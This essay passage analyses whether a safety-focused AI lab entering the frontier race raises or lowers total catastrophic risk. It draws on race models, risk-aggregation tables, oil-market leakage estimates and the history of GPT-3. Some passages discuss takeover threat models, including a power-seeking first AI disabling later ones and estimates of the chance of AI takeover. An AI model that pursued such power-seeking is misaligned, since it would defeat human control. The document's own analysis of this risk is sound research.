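The effect of a new lab may depend on whom it overtakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning anyway. If enmity is high and it is close enough to have a chance, it uses the technology without waiting, and the shared risk can then be higher than if the two were level. The pattern also holds with three players. A careful lab that stays well behind the leaders would therefore do little harm, but one that overtook a strong rival could lead that rival to take more risk to catch up.

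In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This is evidence that people react to competition much as the models assume, though a company's board has far more at stake and more time to think.

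Stafford and colleagues' work also complicates S, the term for risk removed when rivals become safer, because making a dangerous technology safer can tempt competitors to use it sooner. In one of their low-enmity examples, the weaker side holds back when using its most powerful version carries a risk of disaster between about 17% and 20%. If safety research brings that risk just below 17%, the weaker side stops waiting, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Larger safety improvements reduce the overall risk. A lab that publishes a safety method therefore cannot count the whole improvement as S without considering what its rivals will now be willing to release.

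Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when capabilities are revealed, rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically to win if they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An entrant that reaches the front and publishes its results may therefore do more harm than one that publishes the same results from well behind.

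### Believing that one is the safer lab

Being safety-minded can itself be a reason to hurry. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares deploying a powerful AI first with letting a rival do so. If both are equally safe, the cost of a catastrophe is the same in either case and cancels out, so even an enormous cost does not discourage a player from going first. If a player believes it is safer than its rival, the cost no longer cancels. Its extra reason to go first is

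C(π_self − π_rival)

where C is the cost of a catastrophe and each π is the believed probability that the AI is safe. With invented numbers, if C is 100 and the player rates itself at 80% and its rival at 60%, going first is worth 20 more to it. The more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan calls this the saviour's trap.

If the belief is correct and the rival is about to deploy, going first lowers the risk. Going first can raise the risk if the belief is wrong, if both sides hold it about themselves, or if the rival would have waited. In Tan's model, safety improves with time, so deploying early also gives up research that would have made the system safer. The formula also assumes that if one player holds back, its rival will deploy.

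Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop that last assumption and let two firms watch and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), purely selfish firms always race when the risk of disaster is low enough, but when it is high enough, pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when each would have stopped if the other did.

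Neither paper models a third firm joining the race, but the result about trust is relevant to how a safety-motivated lab presents itself. The lab's presence could make restraint easier if rivals believe it would stop when they did, but they have less reason to stop if they interpret its argument for staying at the frontier as a promise never to stop.

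## Whether safety counts only in the lab that builds the decisive system

In the basic race model, only the winner's precautions matter. If the real race works that way, a careful lab that comes second speeds up the race without reducing risk through its own precautions. Because it doesn't build the decisive system, its p is zero, and it can pass the net-risk test only through S, the risk it removes by making rivals safer.

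### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the main premises of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but not from the failure of a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because nobody would survive it. Methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems therefore have to work on the first attempt with a dangerous one, which Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

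Building a weak, safe system does not remove the danger, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He therefore thinks a safe system makes a lasting difference only if it is powerful enough to stop the other developers and its owner uses it to do so. He calls this a pivotal use. His example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but he thinks anything that worked would need nearly as much power.

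A careful lab in second place never gets to build the decisive system. If the leader's system fails, everyone dies before the careful lab has finished its own. If the leader's system succeeds and the leader stops the other developers, nobody needs the careful lab's system.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic. Its author thinks that reaching AGI matters mainly if a lab then uses it to prevent others from building reckless AI, and doubts that Anthropic can get far enough ahead to do that. The author thinks Anthropic now shortens timelines only slightly, but that its presence pushes OpenAI to release models less carefully.

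Some people who want their own side to win the race also believe that a lead could be decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several such claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Amodei has written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage.

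These claims are mainly about countries, and a country's lead doesn't depend on any single lab. Anthropic made a similar claim about companies in a 2023 investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Three companies still shared the frontier in the spring of 2026, so the prediction has not yet come true.

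### Three ways to combine the labs' risks

Suppose three labs each have a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a fourth lab joins with a risk of either 20% or 15%. The effect on total risk depends on how the labs' risks combine.

| What decides the outcome | How failures are related | Three labs | Fourth lab at 20% joins | Fourth lab at 15% joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system, which each lab is equally likely to build | Makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 18.75% |
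| Any lab's failure is enough for a catastrophe | Independent | 48.8% | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Any lab's failure is enough for a catastrophe | Complete overlap | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any lab's safe system protects everyone | Independent | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Any lab's safe system protects everyone | Complete overlap | 20% | 20% | 15% |

If one system decides the outcome, total risk is the average of the labs' risks. The careful lab lowers that average from 20% to 18.75%, whether it joins the three other labs or replaces a fourth lab with a 20% risk. The first term of the accounting identity uses this average.

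If a failure at any one lab is enough and failures are independent, the chance that all three labs succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, which leaves a risk of 48.8%. Adding the careful lab multiplies the chance of success by 0.85 and raises the risk to 56.5%. Any added lab raises the risk unless it is perfectly safe. If the careful lab instead takes the place of a fourth lab with a 20% chance of failure, the risk falls from 59.0% to 56.5%. The choice between the additive and fixed-slot models therefore matters much more under this rule than when one system decides the outcome.

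In practice, labs' failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because labs train their models in similar ways and may miss the same problem. If the overlap were complete, the safer lab would fail only when the others do too, so its joining would neither add nor remove risk.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed the theory behind these rules in 1983 to explain how communities provide public goods, which benefit even people who don't contribute. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates it with a city's defences. If the city's safety depends on the lowest point of a single wall, it is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety is a best-shot good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to AI. Unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, as with a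 weakest link. A breakthrough in making systems robust could be a best shot, since every developer could use it. A lab could make such a breakthrough and share it without ever building the decisive system.

The two kinds of good also create different incentives. In Varian's weakest-link case, each party matches the others' effort up to the level it thinks worthwhile, so the least willing party sets the standard and any extra care by the rest is wasted. In the best-shot case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. A lab famous for safety research might therefore lead its rivals to do less of their own, which would cancel part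 of S. But AI companies need much of this research to make their products reliable, which should limit the effect.

### Between one decisive system and many dangerous ones

In Yudkowsky's argument, a failed system could kill everyone even if no developer could dominate the world. A safe system, however, ends the danger only if its owner stops later systems or protects people from them.

It is possible to calculate what happens between the two extremes. Suppose the labs in the example reach the dangerous level of capability one after another, and their failures are independent. Each failure is a catastrophe. Each success has some chance of ending the danger from all later systems. The risks are then:

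| Chance that a safe system ends the danger | Without the careful lab | Careful lab comes first | Careful lab comes second | Careful lab comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 31.2% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| 0% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

The claim that a careful runner-up makes nothing safer holds exactly in the top row. In the middle row, coming second helps a little, because the careful lab may end the danger before the two riskier labs behind it finish. If the careful lab is equally likely to finish in any of the four places, its entry lowers total risk when the chance that a safe system ends the danger is above about 44%. These figures leave out acceleration and any change in how rivals behave, so the real threshold could be higher or lower.

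Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model when a first, power-seeking AI could disable any later ones. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack before a second AI arrives and prepares a defence. In one of their examples, if the times are in days, the attack takes about 6 days to prepare, the second AI arrives about 60 days after the first, and its defence takes about 3 days to prepare, so the first AI almost certainly wins. If the attack takes 30 days and the second AI arrives only 15 days after the first, the first almost certainly loses.

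A new frontier lab shortens the lags between developers, which makes it less likely that any single system decides the outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think this is good. If only a tenth of superintelligent AIs share human values, a world with one dominant AI has a one-in-ten chance of going well. In a world with many AIs, a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions with others. They grant that long wars between AIs could reverse this conclusion. On MIRI's premises, more developers mostly means more chances of a fatal failure.

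Several arguments suggest that a small lead would not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a developer might need to be fifteen capability levels ahead of its rivals to dominate them, but each step forward puts it only one level ahead. States could also steal the leader's model. The paper puts AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, while keeping out the most capable states requires level five. A country that feared domination could sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons.

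History also gives little support to the idea that the first developer wins everything. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that Thomas Edison's success with electricity made him rich but barely changed the balance of power. According to an essay in Lawfare, AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. The counterargument is that earlier technologies did not improve themselves. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress could give one project dominance, but he later conceded that his argument contained a big mistake.

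The case for a decisive lead thus depends mostly on how fast AI can improve itself. The small gaps between labs in 2026 are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be once AI is improving itself. Theft and copying make domination by one lab less likely, but they also give more groups dangerous capabilities. If a reckless group steals a careful lab's model and removes its safeguards, the careful lab has supplied the least safe system in use.

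### How much S would have to achieve

In the example with four labs, if one system decides the outcome, the careful lab could raise each rival's risk from 20% to as much as 21.7% without increasing total risk. If any independent failure is enough, it would have to lower each rival's risk from 20% to about 15.5%, almost its own level, to avoid increasing total risk. The less decisive the first system is, the more a safety-motivated lab has to rely on changing how others behave.

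The race to the top is supposed to spread safety practices to rival labs. Amodei says that rivals' interest in a practice rises "almost without fail" once they have lost recruits over it, and that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they are decentralised and often implicit. That also makes them hard for outsiders to check. In this account, he does not name any company that changed a practice for this reason, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

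Competition for researchers could plausibly push rival labs to adopt safer practices, because there are few researchers to hire and labs lose valuable people when they disappoint them. This works best for practices that candidates can see and care about. Secure storage of models or slow, unglamorous testing may matter more for safety without affecting where anyone chooses to work. Recruitment can also make rivals less safe. If a researcher turns down OpenAI because Anthropic is more careful, OpenAI has a reason to improve, but it also has one fewer person inside to argue for improvement.

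Amodei's view that a lab can do this without a lead, though less strongly, fits the recruitment mechanism. A lab needs good pay, interesting work and enough chips to attract people, and a company somewhat behind the leader can offer all three. A lead adds prestige and revenue, and rivals will find it harder to claim that a precaution is impractical if the market leader takes it. Amodei does not estimate how much stronger the effect is for the leader. If it is only slightly stronger, a lab could stay a few months behind, keep most of its S and put less pressure on the leader. It would also be less likely to build the decisive system, which is a large loss if one system decides the outcome but a small one if many do.

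### Rivals that copy safety practices

The best-documented case of possible copying is the responsible scaling policy, a published plan that ties a company's precautions to how dangerous its models become. Anthropic released the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. We would expect this order and timing if Anthropic had set an example.

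But all three companies also faced other pressure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to developers. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic may have made the idea look practical and brought it forward by some months, but METR and the governments would probably have obtained something similar without Anthropic.

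In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against the use of its newest model to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same for a new product in July. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but it may also have acted independently, because both companies' models were reaching similar levels of biological knowledge at about the same time and OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards at that level.

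A written safety policy may also do little to change a lab's conduct. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework does not bind OpenAI to particular precautions. The framework lets OpenAI consider competitors' conduct, which makes the company more tolerant of releasing dangerous capabilities. The paper takes this as a sign of a race to the bottom. A lab's influence can also weaken safety practices elsewhere. Anthropic dropped its own implied commitment to pause even if rivals did not in February 2026, and rivals may copy that too.

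Lack of know-how does not seem to be the main reason labs fail to copy each other's safety techniques. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by experts from many countries and companies, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability, and says coalitions can usually address AI risks better than single companies. If so, publishing one more safety technique achieves less than giving rivals a reason to use the techniques they already have.

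### Evidence and examples that move governments

Laws could provide that reason, and even a small influence on them could reduce risk substantially. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites tentative estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in something like today's world, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he puts it at about 7%. By those estimates, a lab that made such an agreement 3.3 percentage points more likely would lower the risk by about 1.25 percentage points, as much as the careful lab does in the example where one system decides the outcome.

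The most recent case concerns embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. In an essay in the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed them for all frontier labs and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for others. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them and, according to Amodei, the White House had advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. A company that already does something can show officials that it is feasible. But the fact that the accord followed the essay doesn't prove that the essay prompted it. The American government had wanted this kind of access for years. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

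In an older case with a clearer result, California passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Several labs were already doing this voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, so the early scaling policies probably helped. The year before, the bill's author had tried to pass a stricter one, SB 1047. Anthropic asked him to narrow it, then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's net effect on Californian law depends partly on whether its amendments weakened SB 1047 or just made it more workable.

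A lab can also study its own models and give governments evidence of danger. Anthropic foresaw this role for itself if safety proves close to unsolvable. This form of S has the most obvious credibility problem, because officials may reasonably wonder why a company that believes its own warnings keeps building the models.

### Using safe models for defence

Amodei also argues that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. On this view, one safe system can protect everyone. The argument fits cybersecurity quite well, because a defender can find and repair a flaw before an attacker uses it, which benefits everyone who runs the software.

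In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic's investigators then used Claude for defence, to analyse the large amount of data from the attack. Other companies were also building defensive tools, such as Google's Big Sleep, which had been finding unknown flaws in widely used software since 2024. Only the protection that Anthropic adds beyond what such tools would have provided anyway counts towards S.

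Defence against an AI that has escaped human control would be much harder. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack can be easier than defence and people may not trust the good ones with enough power or resources. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that obeys its owners would also have to stay within the laws that bind them, unlike a hostile one. For example, a company could not lawfully let its model break into a foreign data centre to shut down a dangerous system there, even if the model were able to.

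A lab's position in the race matters more for defence than for setting an example. A lab six months behind can still publish a good safety method or accept outside evaluators, but its models will be less able to protect anyone from a system six months more advanced.

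## Measured substitution in fossil fuel markets

Nobody has measured ρ, the replacement share, for AI labs, but economists have long studied its equivalent for oil and coal. When a country stops drilling an oil field to reduce global oil use, producers elsewhere may respond by pumping more. The leakage rate is the share of the cut that this extra production offsets. At a leakage rate of 100%, known as perfect substitution, stopping would not reduce global oil use at all.

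### Deriving the leakage rate

Withholding oil raises its price, which leads other producers to replace it. How much they replace depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, ε_s, is the percentage by which producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, ε_d, is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases in response to the same increase, and it is negative because they buy less.

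Suppose a country withholds 1% of the world's oil and the price rises by x%. Other producers pump ε_s·x% more and buyers use |ε_d|·x% less. The price settles when the two responses together fill the gap:

ε_s·x + |ε_d|·x = 1

The price rise is therefore 1/(ε_s + |ε_d|), and the share of the withheld oil that other producers replace is

L = ε_s/(ε_s + |ε_d|)

If the supply elasticity ε_s is 0.6 and the demand elasticity ε_d is −0.4, a 1% price rise leads other producers to pump 0.6% more and buyers to use 0.4% less. Other producers therefore replace 60% of the withheld oil, and the world avoids burning the remaining 40%. The leakage rate depends only on the ratio of the elasticities. If both were ten times smaller, the price would have to rise ten times as much, but the leakage rate would still be 60%.

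Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same formula and point out that substitution would be perfect only if buyers ignored the price completely or other producers were willing to supply any amount at the current price. They find both implausible for oil. They add that withholding oil reduces emissions only if somebody would otherwise have produced it; closing a well that was about to shut anyway has no effect.

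### Cutting supply and cutting demand

A country can also try to reduce emissions by using less oil itself. The price then falls, and buyers elsewhere use more. The share of the cut that they offset, the leakage rate, is |ε_d|/(ε_s + |ε_d|), or 40% in the example. In this simple model, the leakage rates from cutting supply and from cutting demand add up to 100%. If a country pumps one barrel less and also burns one barrel less, the world price doesn't change, so nobody else reacts and world consumption falls by exactly one barrel. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, recommends combining the two kinds of cut for this reason.

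Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil but uses less than 0.3%. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) modelled the effects of cutting Norway's oil production or its consumption. They took long-run elasticities of about 0.5 for both buyers and most producers from earlier research, and treated OPEC, the group of large oil exporters, as a single seller that maximises its income. In the model, other producers replaced 55% of the oil that Norway stopped pumping, and buyers abroad took up 45% of the oil that Norway stopped using.

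The effects on emissions differ more than these figures suggest, because higher oil prices lead some buyers to switch to coal and gas, while lower prices lead some to switch from coal and gas to oil. When this switching and the emissions from extraction are included, the world avoids 35% of the emissions from oil that Norway leaves in the ground and 68% of the emissions from oil that it stops burning. Fæhn and colleagues still concluded that Norway should achieve about two-thirds of its cuts to world emissions by pumping less oil, because it would lose little money by giving up its least profitable oil.

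Their results depend heavily on how the market behaves:

| Assumption | Emissions avoided by cutting supply | Emissions avoided by cutting demand |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 35% | 68% |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 49% | 54% |
| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 20% | 83% |
| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 53% | 50% |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0.5% | 102.5% |

Perfect substitution appears only in the bottom row, where OPEC pumps whatever amount keeps the price steady. Cutting Norwegian supply then barely reduces global emissions. Cutting Norwegian demand reduces them by slightly more than the emissions from burning the oil, because OPEC also avoids the emissions from pumping it. Full replacement is therefore possible in theory, but it requires a supplier with a lot of spare capacity and a reason to fill any gap.

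### Estimates for oil

The best-known estimate is for added supply, which is closer to founding a new lab. The proposed Keystone XL pipeline would have carried oil from Canada's oil sands to the United States. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) estimated its effect with a simple supply-and-demand model. Each extra barrel would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, according to Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*, so it would displace only 0.4 barrels from other producers. The pipeline could therefore add up to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about four times the State Department's highest estimate of 27 million.

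The lower end of their range was zero, because the pipeline adds nothing if the same oil would have reached the market by another route. Replying to critics, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) explained that the result depends on how much extra oil the pipeline would cause companies to produce, and acknowledged deep uncertainty about this. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the project changes what its own customers produce, and then how the rest of the market reacts. The market model covers only the market's reaction, and for Keystone XL the change in customers' production mattered more.

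Prest and colleagues collected published long-run elasticity estimates, 21 for demand, which average −0.33, and nine for supply, which average 0.42. These averages give a leakage rate of 56%, and drawing pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times gave a mean of 57%. The most extreme pairs give about 32% and 82%. They excluded three demand estimates as implausible. Combined with the average supply estimate, two of those (−0.04 and −0.05) would give leakage of about 90%, and the third (−1.21) would give about 26%.

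They then considered whether the replacement oil is dirtier or cleaner than the oil it replaces. Let e_q be the emissions from a withheld barrel and e the emissions from a typical replacement barrel. Withholding the barrel changes emissions by

−e_q + L·e

An average barrel emits about 520 kilograms of greenhouse gases over its life, but withholding it saves about 220 kilograms. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands emits about 650 kilograms, and withholding it saves about 350.

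A producer of clean oil might use the same formula to argue that the world needs it to keep pumping. The argument works only if L·e is greater than e_q. With leakage of 57%, the replacement oil would have to be more than 1.75 times as dirty. Oil rarely varies that much because most of its emissions come from burning it. Regional averages run only from 480 to 570 kilograms a barrel. Withholding a barrel lowered emissions in 98.7% of 1.53 million simulations with different kinds of oil. But the threshold falls as leakage rises, and at 90% leakage, replacement oil 1.12 times as dirty would be enough.

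*Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest major estimate. It covers 84 reforms of taxes on oil production between 2000 and 2019, comparing the same companies' operations in countries that changed their taxes and countries that did not. When a tax rose by one percentage point, companies spent 2.6% less on exploration. They kept pumping existing conventional wells as before but produced less shale oil and other unconventional oil. There was no sign that companies moved their exploration to other countries, so any replacement has to come mainly through the world price.

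Ahlvik and colleagues put these responses into a model of the oil market up to 2100. If only the OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, raised their production taxes by 20 percentage points, other countries would replace 16% to 37% of the lost oil in the first five years. They would replace 58% to 82% of the annual loss by the end of the century, and 47% to 73% of the total loss over the whole period. The ranges reflect demand elasticities between −0.2 and −0.5, with less of the oil replaced when buyers respond more to price.

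Leakage can be close to zero in the very short run, but it grows as companies find and develop new fields. Kilian and Patel, in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil Supply*, used the 2026 war to test how quickly American producers respond to prices, and found that their supply elasticity over a month or a quarter is effectively zero. An estimate of whether others will replace a withheld barrel therefore needs to specify a time period.

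These leakage rates depend partly on the models used to estimate them. Economists can't observe foreign oil replacing a particular Norwegian barrel, so they measure how supply and demand respond to price and calculate the leakage rate from that. The standard formula gives full replacement only at extreme input values. The data do show that buyers use less oil when it costs more, which rules out full replacement unless a supplier like OPEC holds the price down.

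### Perfect substitution in court

American agencies used to rely on perfect substitution when they approved coal mining on public land, an argument that E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* described as recurring. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The case concerned four leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines, which together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau of Land Management had concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce national emissions, because power stations would get the same amount of coal elsewhere.

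The judges found no evidence for this in the bureau's files. The bureau had written that the replacement coal would cost more, yet it assumed that the higher price would not affect how much coal people used. But in the high-cost scenario of a government forecast that the bureau relied on, coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main scenario, and the country used 16% less of it. The court called the assumption "irrational" because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

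The ruling was narrower than that word suggests. The court held that the bureau could not assume a leakage rate of 100% without evidence. It sent the decision back for a better analysis but left the leases in force. It did not estimate how much coal others would replace or require the bureau to use a particular economic model. Under the law in question, an agency may even choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons.

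Two years later, the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) in Australia cited this decision in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*. A company wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine to produce coking coal, which steelmakers use. Burning the coal would release at least 36 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company argued that without its mine, others would open in countries such as India and Indonesia, and would be dirtier because Australian mines meet higher environmental standards.

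The court refused permission, partly because of the emissions. It found that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, so production was unlikely to move to dirtier mines abroad. It also found that India or Indonesia might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. The company had offered no evidence about prices or alternative supplies from which anyone could calculate the effect.

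The economic reasoning here is uneven. If other Australian mines could supply the steelmakers, they might have replaced much of the coal from Rocky Hill, though with coal that was no dirtier. The finding refutes the company's claim that refusing the mine would raise emissions, but it does little against the claim that refusal would leave them roughly unchanged. The judge also reasoned that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because somebody else might cause it instead. That is a moral and legal principle that does not depend on the leakage rate, so no measurement of the coal market could confirm or refute it.

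The decision soon influenced others. The state's planning commission refused another large coal mine, Bylong, in September 2019 on similar climate grounds, according to the legal commentary *Gloucester Resources case*. In the United States, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) dealt with the stronger claim that refusing an offshore oil project in Alaska would raise emissions, because dirtier foreign oil would replace it. The government's calculation left out the fall in foreign consumption that a higher price would cause, and an appeals court overturned the approval.

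In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies' environmental reviews. Judges may now be less willing to intervene when an agency claims perfect substitution, but the ruling has no bearing on whether such a claim is true.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil is nearly uniform and has a world price. AI models differ more from one another, which lowers the replacement share, and an analyst can learn less from their prices. An oil company pumps more when the current or expected price makes a well profitable, while a frontier lab may lose money for years because its investors expect a much larger market later. An analyst could estimate well how customers respond to the price of a chatbot and still not know how fast rivals would improve their models if one lab disappeared.

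The oil formula also leaves out copying. A producer that leaves the oil market takes only its own output with it, while a lab also takes away whatever its rivals would have copied. Suppose each unit of the lab's progress gives its rivals λ units of progress for free. Its departure then removes 1 + λ units before anyone reacts, and if the leakage rate is L, the total loss is

(1 + λ)(1 − L)

With L at 60% and λ at zero, the loss is 0.4 units, as in the oil example. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 0.6, so rivals replace only 40% of the lab's own progress. If λ is above 1.5, rivals end up slower than if the lab had stayed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a withdrawal could slow rivals even though they gain customers, a possibility the oil formula doesn't include.

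A new lab can also enlarge the market. If it shows what AI can do for programmers, it may create customers for every other lab, whereas a new oil field gives people no new reason to drive. Without the lab, both supply and demand would be smaller, so rivals would have less reason to expand, as in the example of a country that cuts its production and consumption together. This matters most for the decision to found a lab, because customers who have discovered a new use will still want it after the lab closes, and its rivals can serve them.

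Other differences make replacement higher in AI than in oil. Nobody else can extract oil that its owner leaves in the ground, but other labs can still make a discovery that one lab chooses not to make, so rivals will probably replace all of it eventually. The 40% of withheld oil that others do not replace can stay in the ground for good, while the equivalent in AI is mostly a delay, which the accounting identity counts through m.

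A lab is also a large buyer of chips. A lab that stops buying them is like a country that cuts its demand for oil, and the effect of time is reversed. Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips hardly changes in the short run. If ε_s is zero, the formula for cutting demand gives leakage of 100%, meaning that other buyers take every chip the lab gives up. The rapid reuse of xAI's data centre by its rivals fits this short-run pattern. Over several years, chipmakers would respond to the lost orders by building less capacity, and leakage would fall. Even if other buyers took every chip, some of the chips would go to companies outside the frontier, so the buyers would not fully replace the lab's progress.

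The clean producer's argument needs the most care when applied to AI. If risk added up like emissions, and rivals replaced 57% of a safety-motivated lab's work, the lab's withdrawal would raise total risk only if the rivals' work were more than 1.75 times as risky as the lab's. Differences of that size are more plausible between labs than between oil fields. But if a single system decides the outcome, risks do not add up this way, and the lab's safety margin and the months of delay matter more than how much of its work rivals replace.

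The oil figures therefore cannot serve as estimates of ρ for AI labs. But full replacement is an empirical claim for labs too, and where economists have measured the responses behind it, they have seldom found it to be true. A lab that defends itself by saying that others would have done all the same work is making the Bureau of Land Management's argument, and it needs evidence of how much they would have done and how soon. Critics who count all of a lab's work as additional also need evidence, since the main long-run estimates of replacement for oil are roughly half, and none is near zero.

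## The historical record of a safety-focused lab speeding up its rivals

Because release dates are public and employees talk to reporters, outsiders can sometimes see an AI lab react to a rival, whereas nobody can see one barrel of oil replace another. A new lab can speed up the field in six main ways. It can push rivals to release products earlier, attract capital, recruit and train researchers, supply ideas that others copy, increase demand for chips, and build models that help build further models. All six can add to m in the accounting identity, and a rushed release can also add to D.

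### OpenAI as the safer alternative to Google

Anthropic's defence has a precedent. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit alternative to Google. Five years later, staff who distrusted OpenAI's leaders left to found Anthropic.

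In between, several of them led the work on scaling laws and GPT-3 that critics blame for starting the race. According to Anthropic, the scaling laws of 2019 were part of the reason for training GPT-3. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that Amodei insisted on scaling fast while some colleagues wanted a more gradual approach. (An early Anthropic employee has said that she is not a reliable source on the company.)

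The critics argue that no other company was ready to train language models at GPT-3's scale, and later events partly support them. The largest comparable model before GPT-3 had 17 billion parameters. Between April and December 2021, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Nvidia with Microsoft all announced models larger than GPT-3. So many similar projects within nine months are hard to explain unless the developers had learned from GPT-3 that increasing model size worked.

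But other companies were already building bigger models. The largest published model grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion a year later, through work at Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3. That eight-month gap probably understates the team's influence, because the team also built GPT-2, which began the trend.

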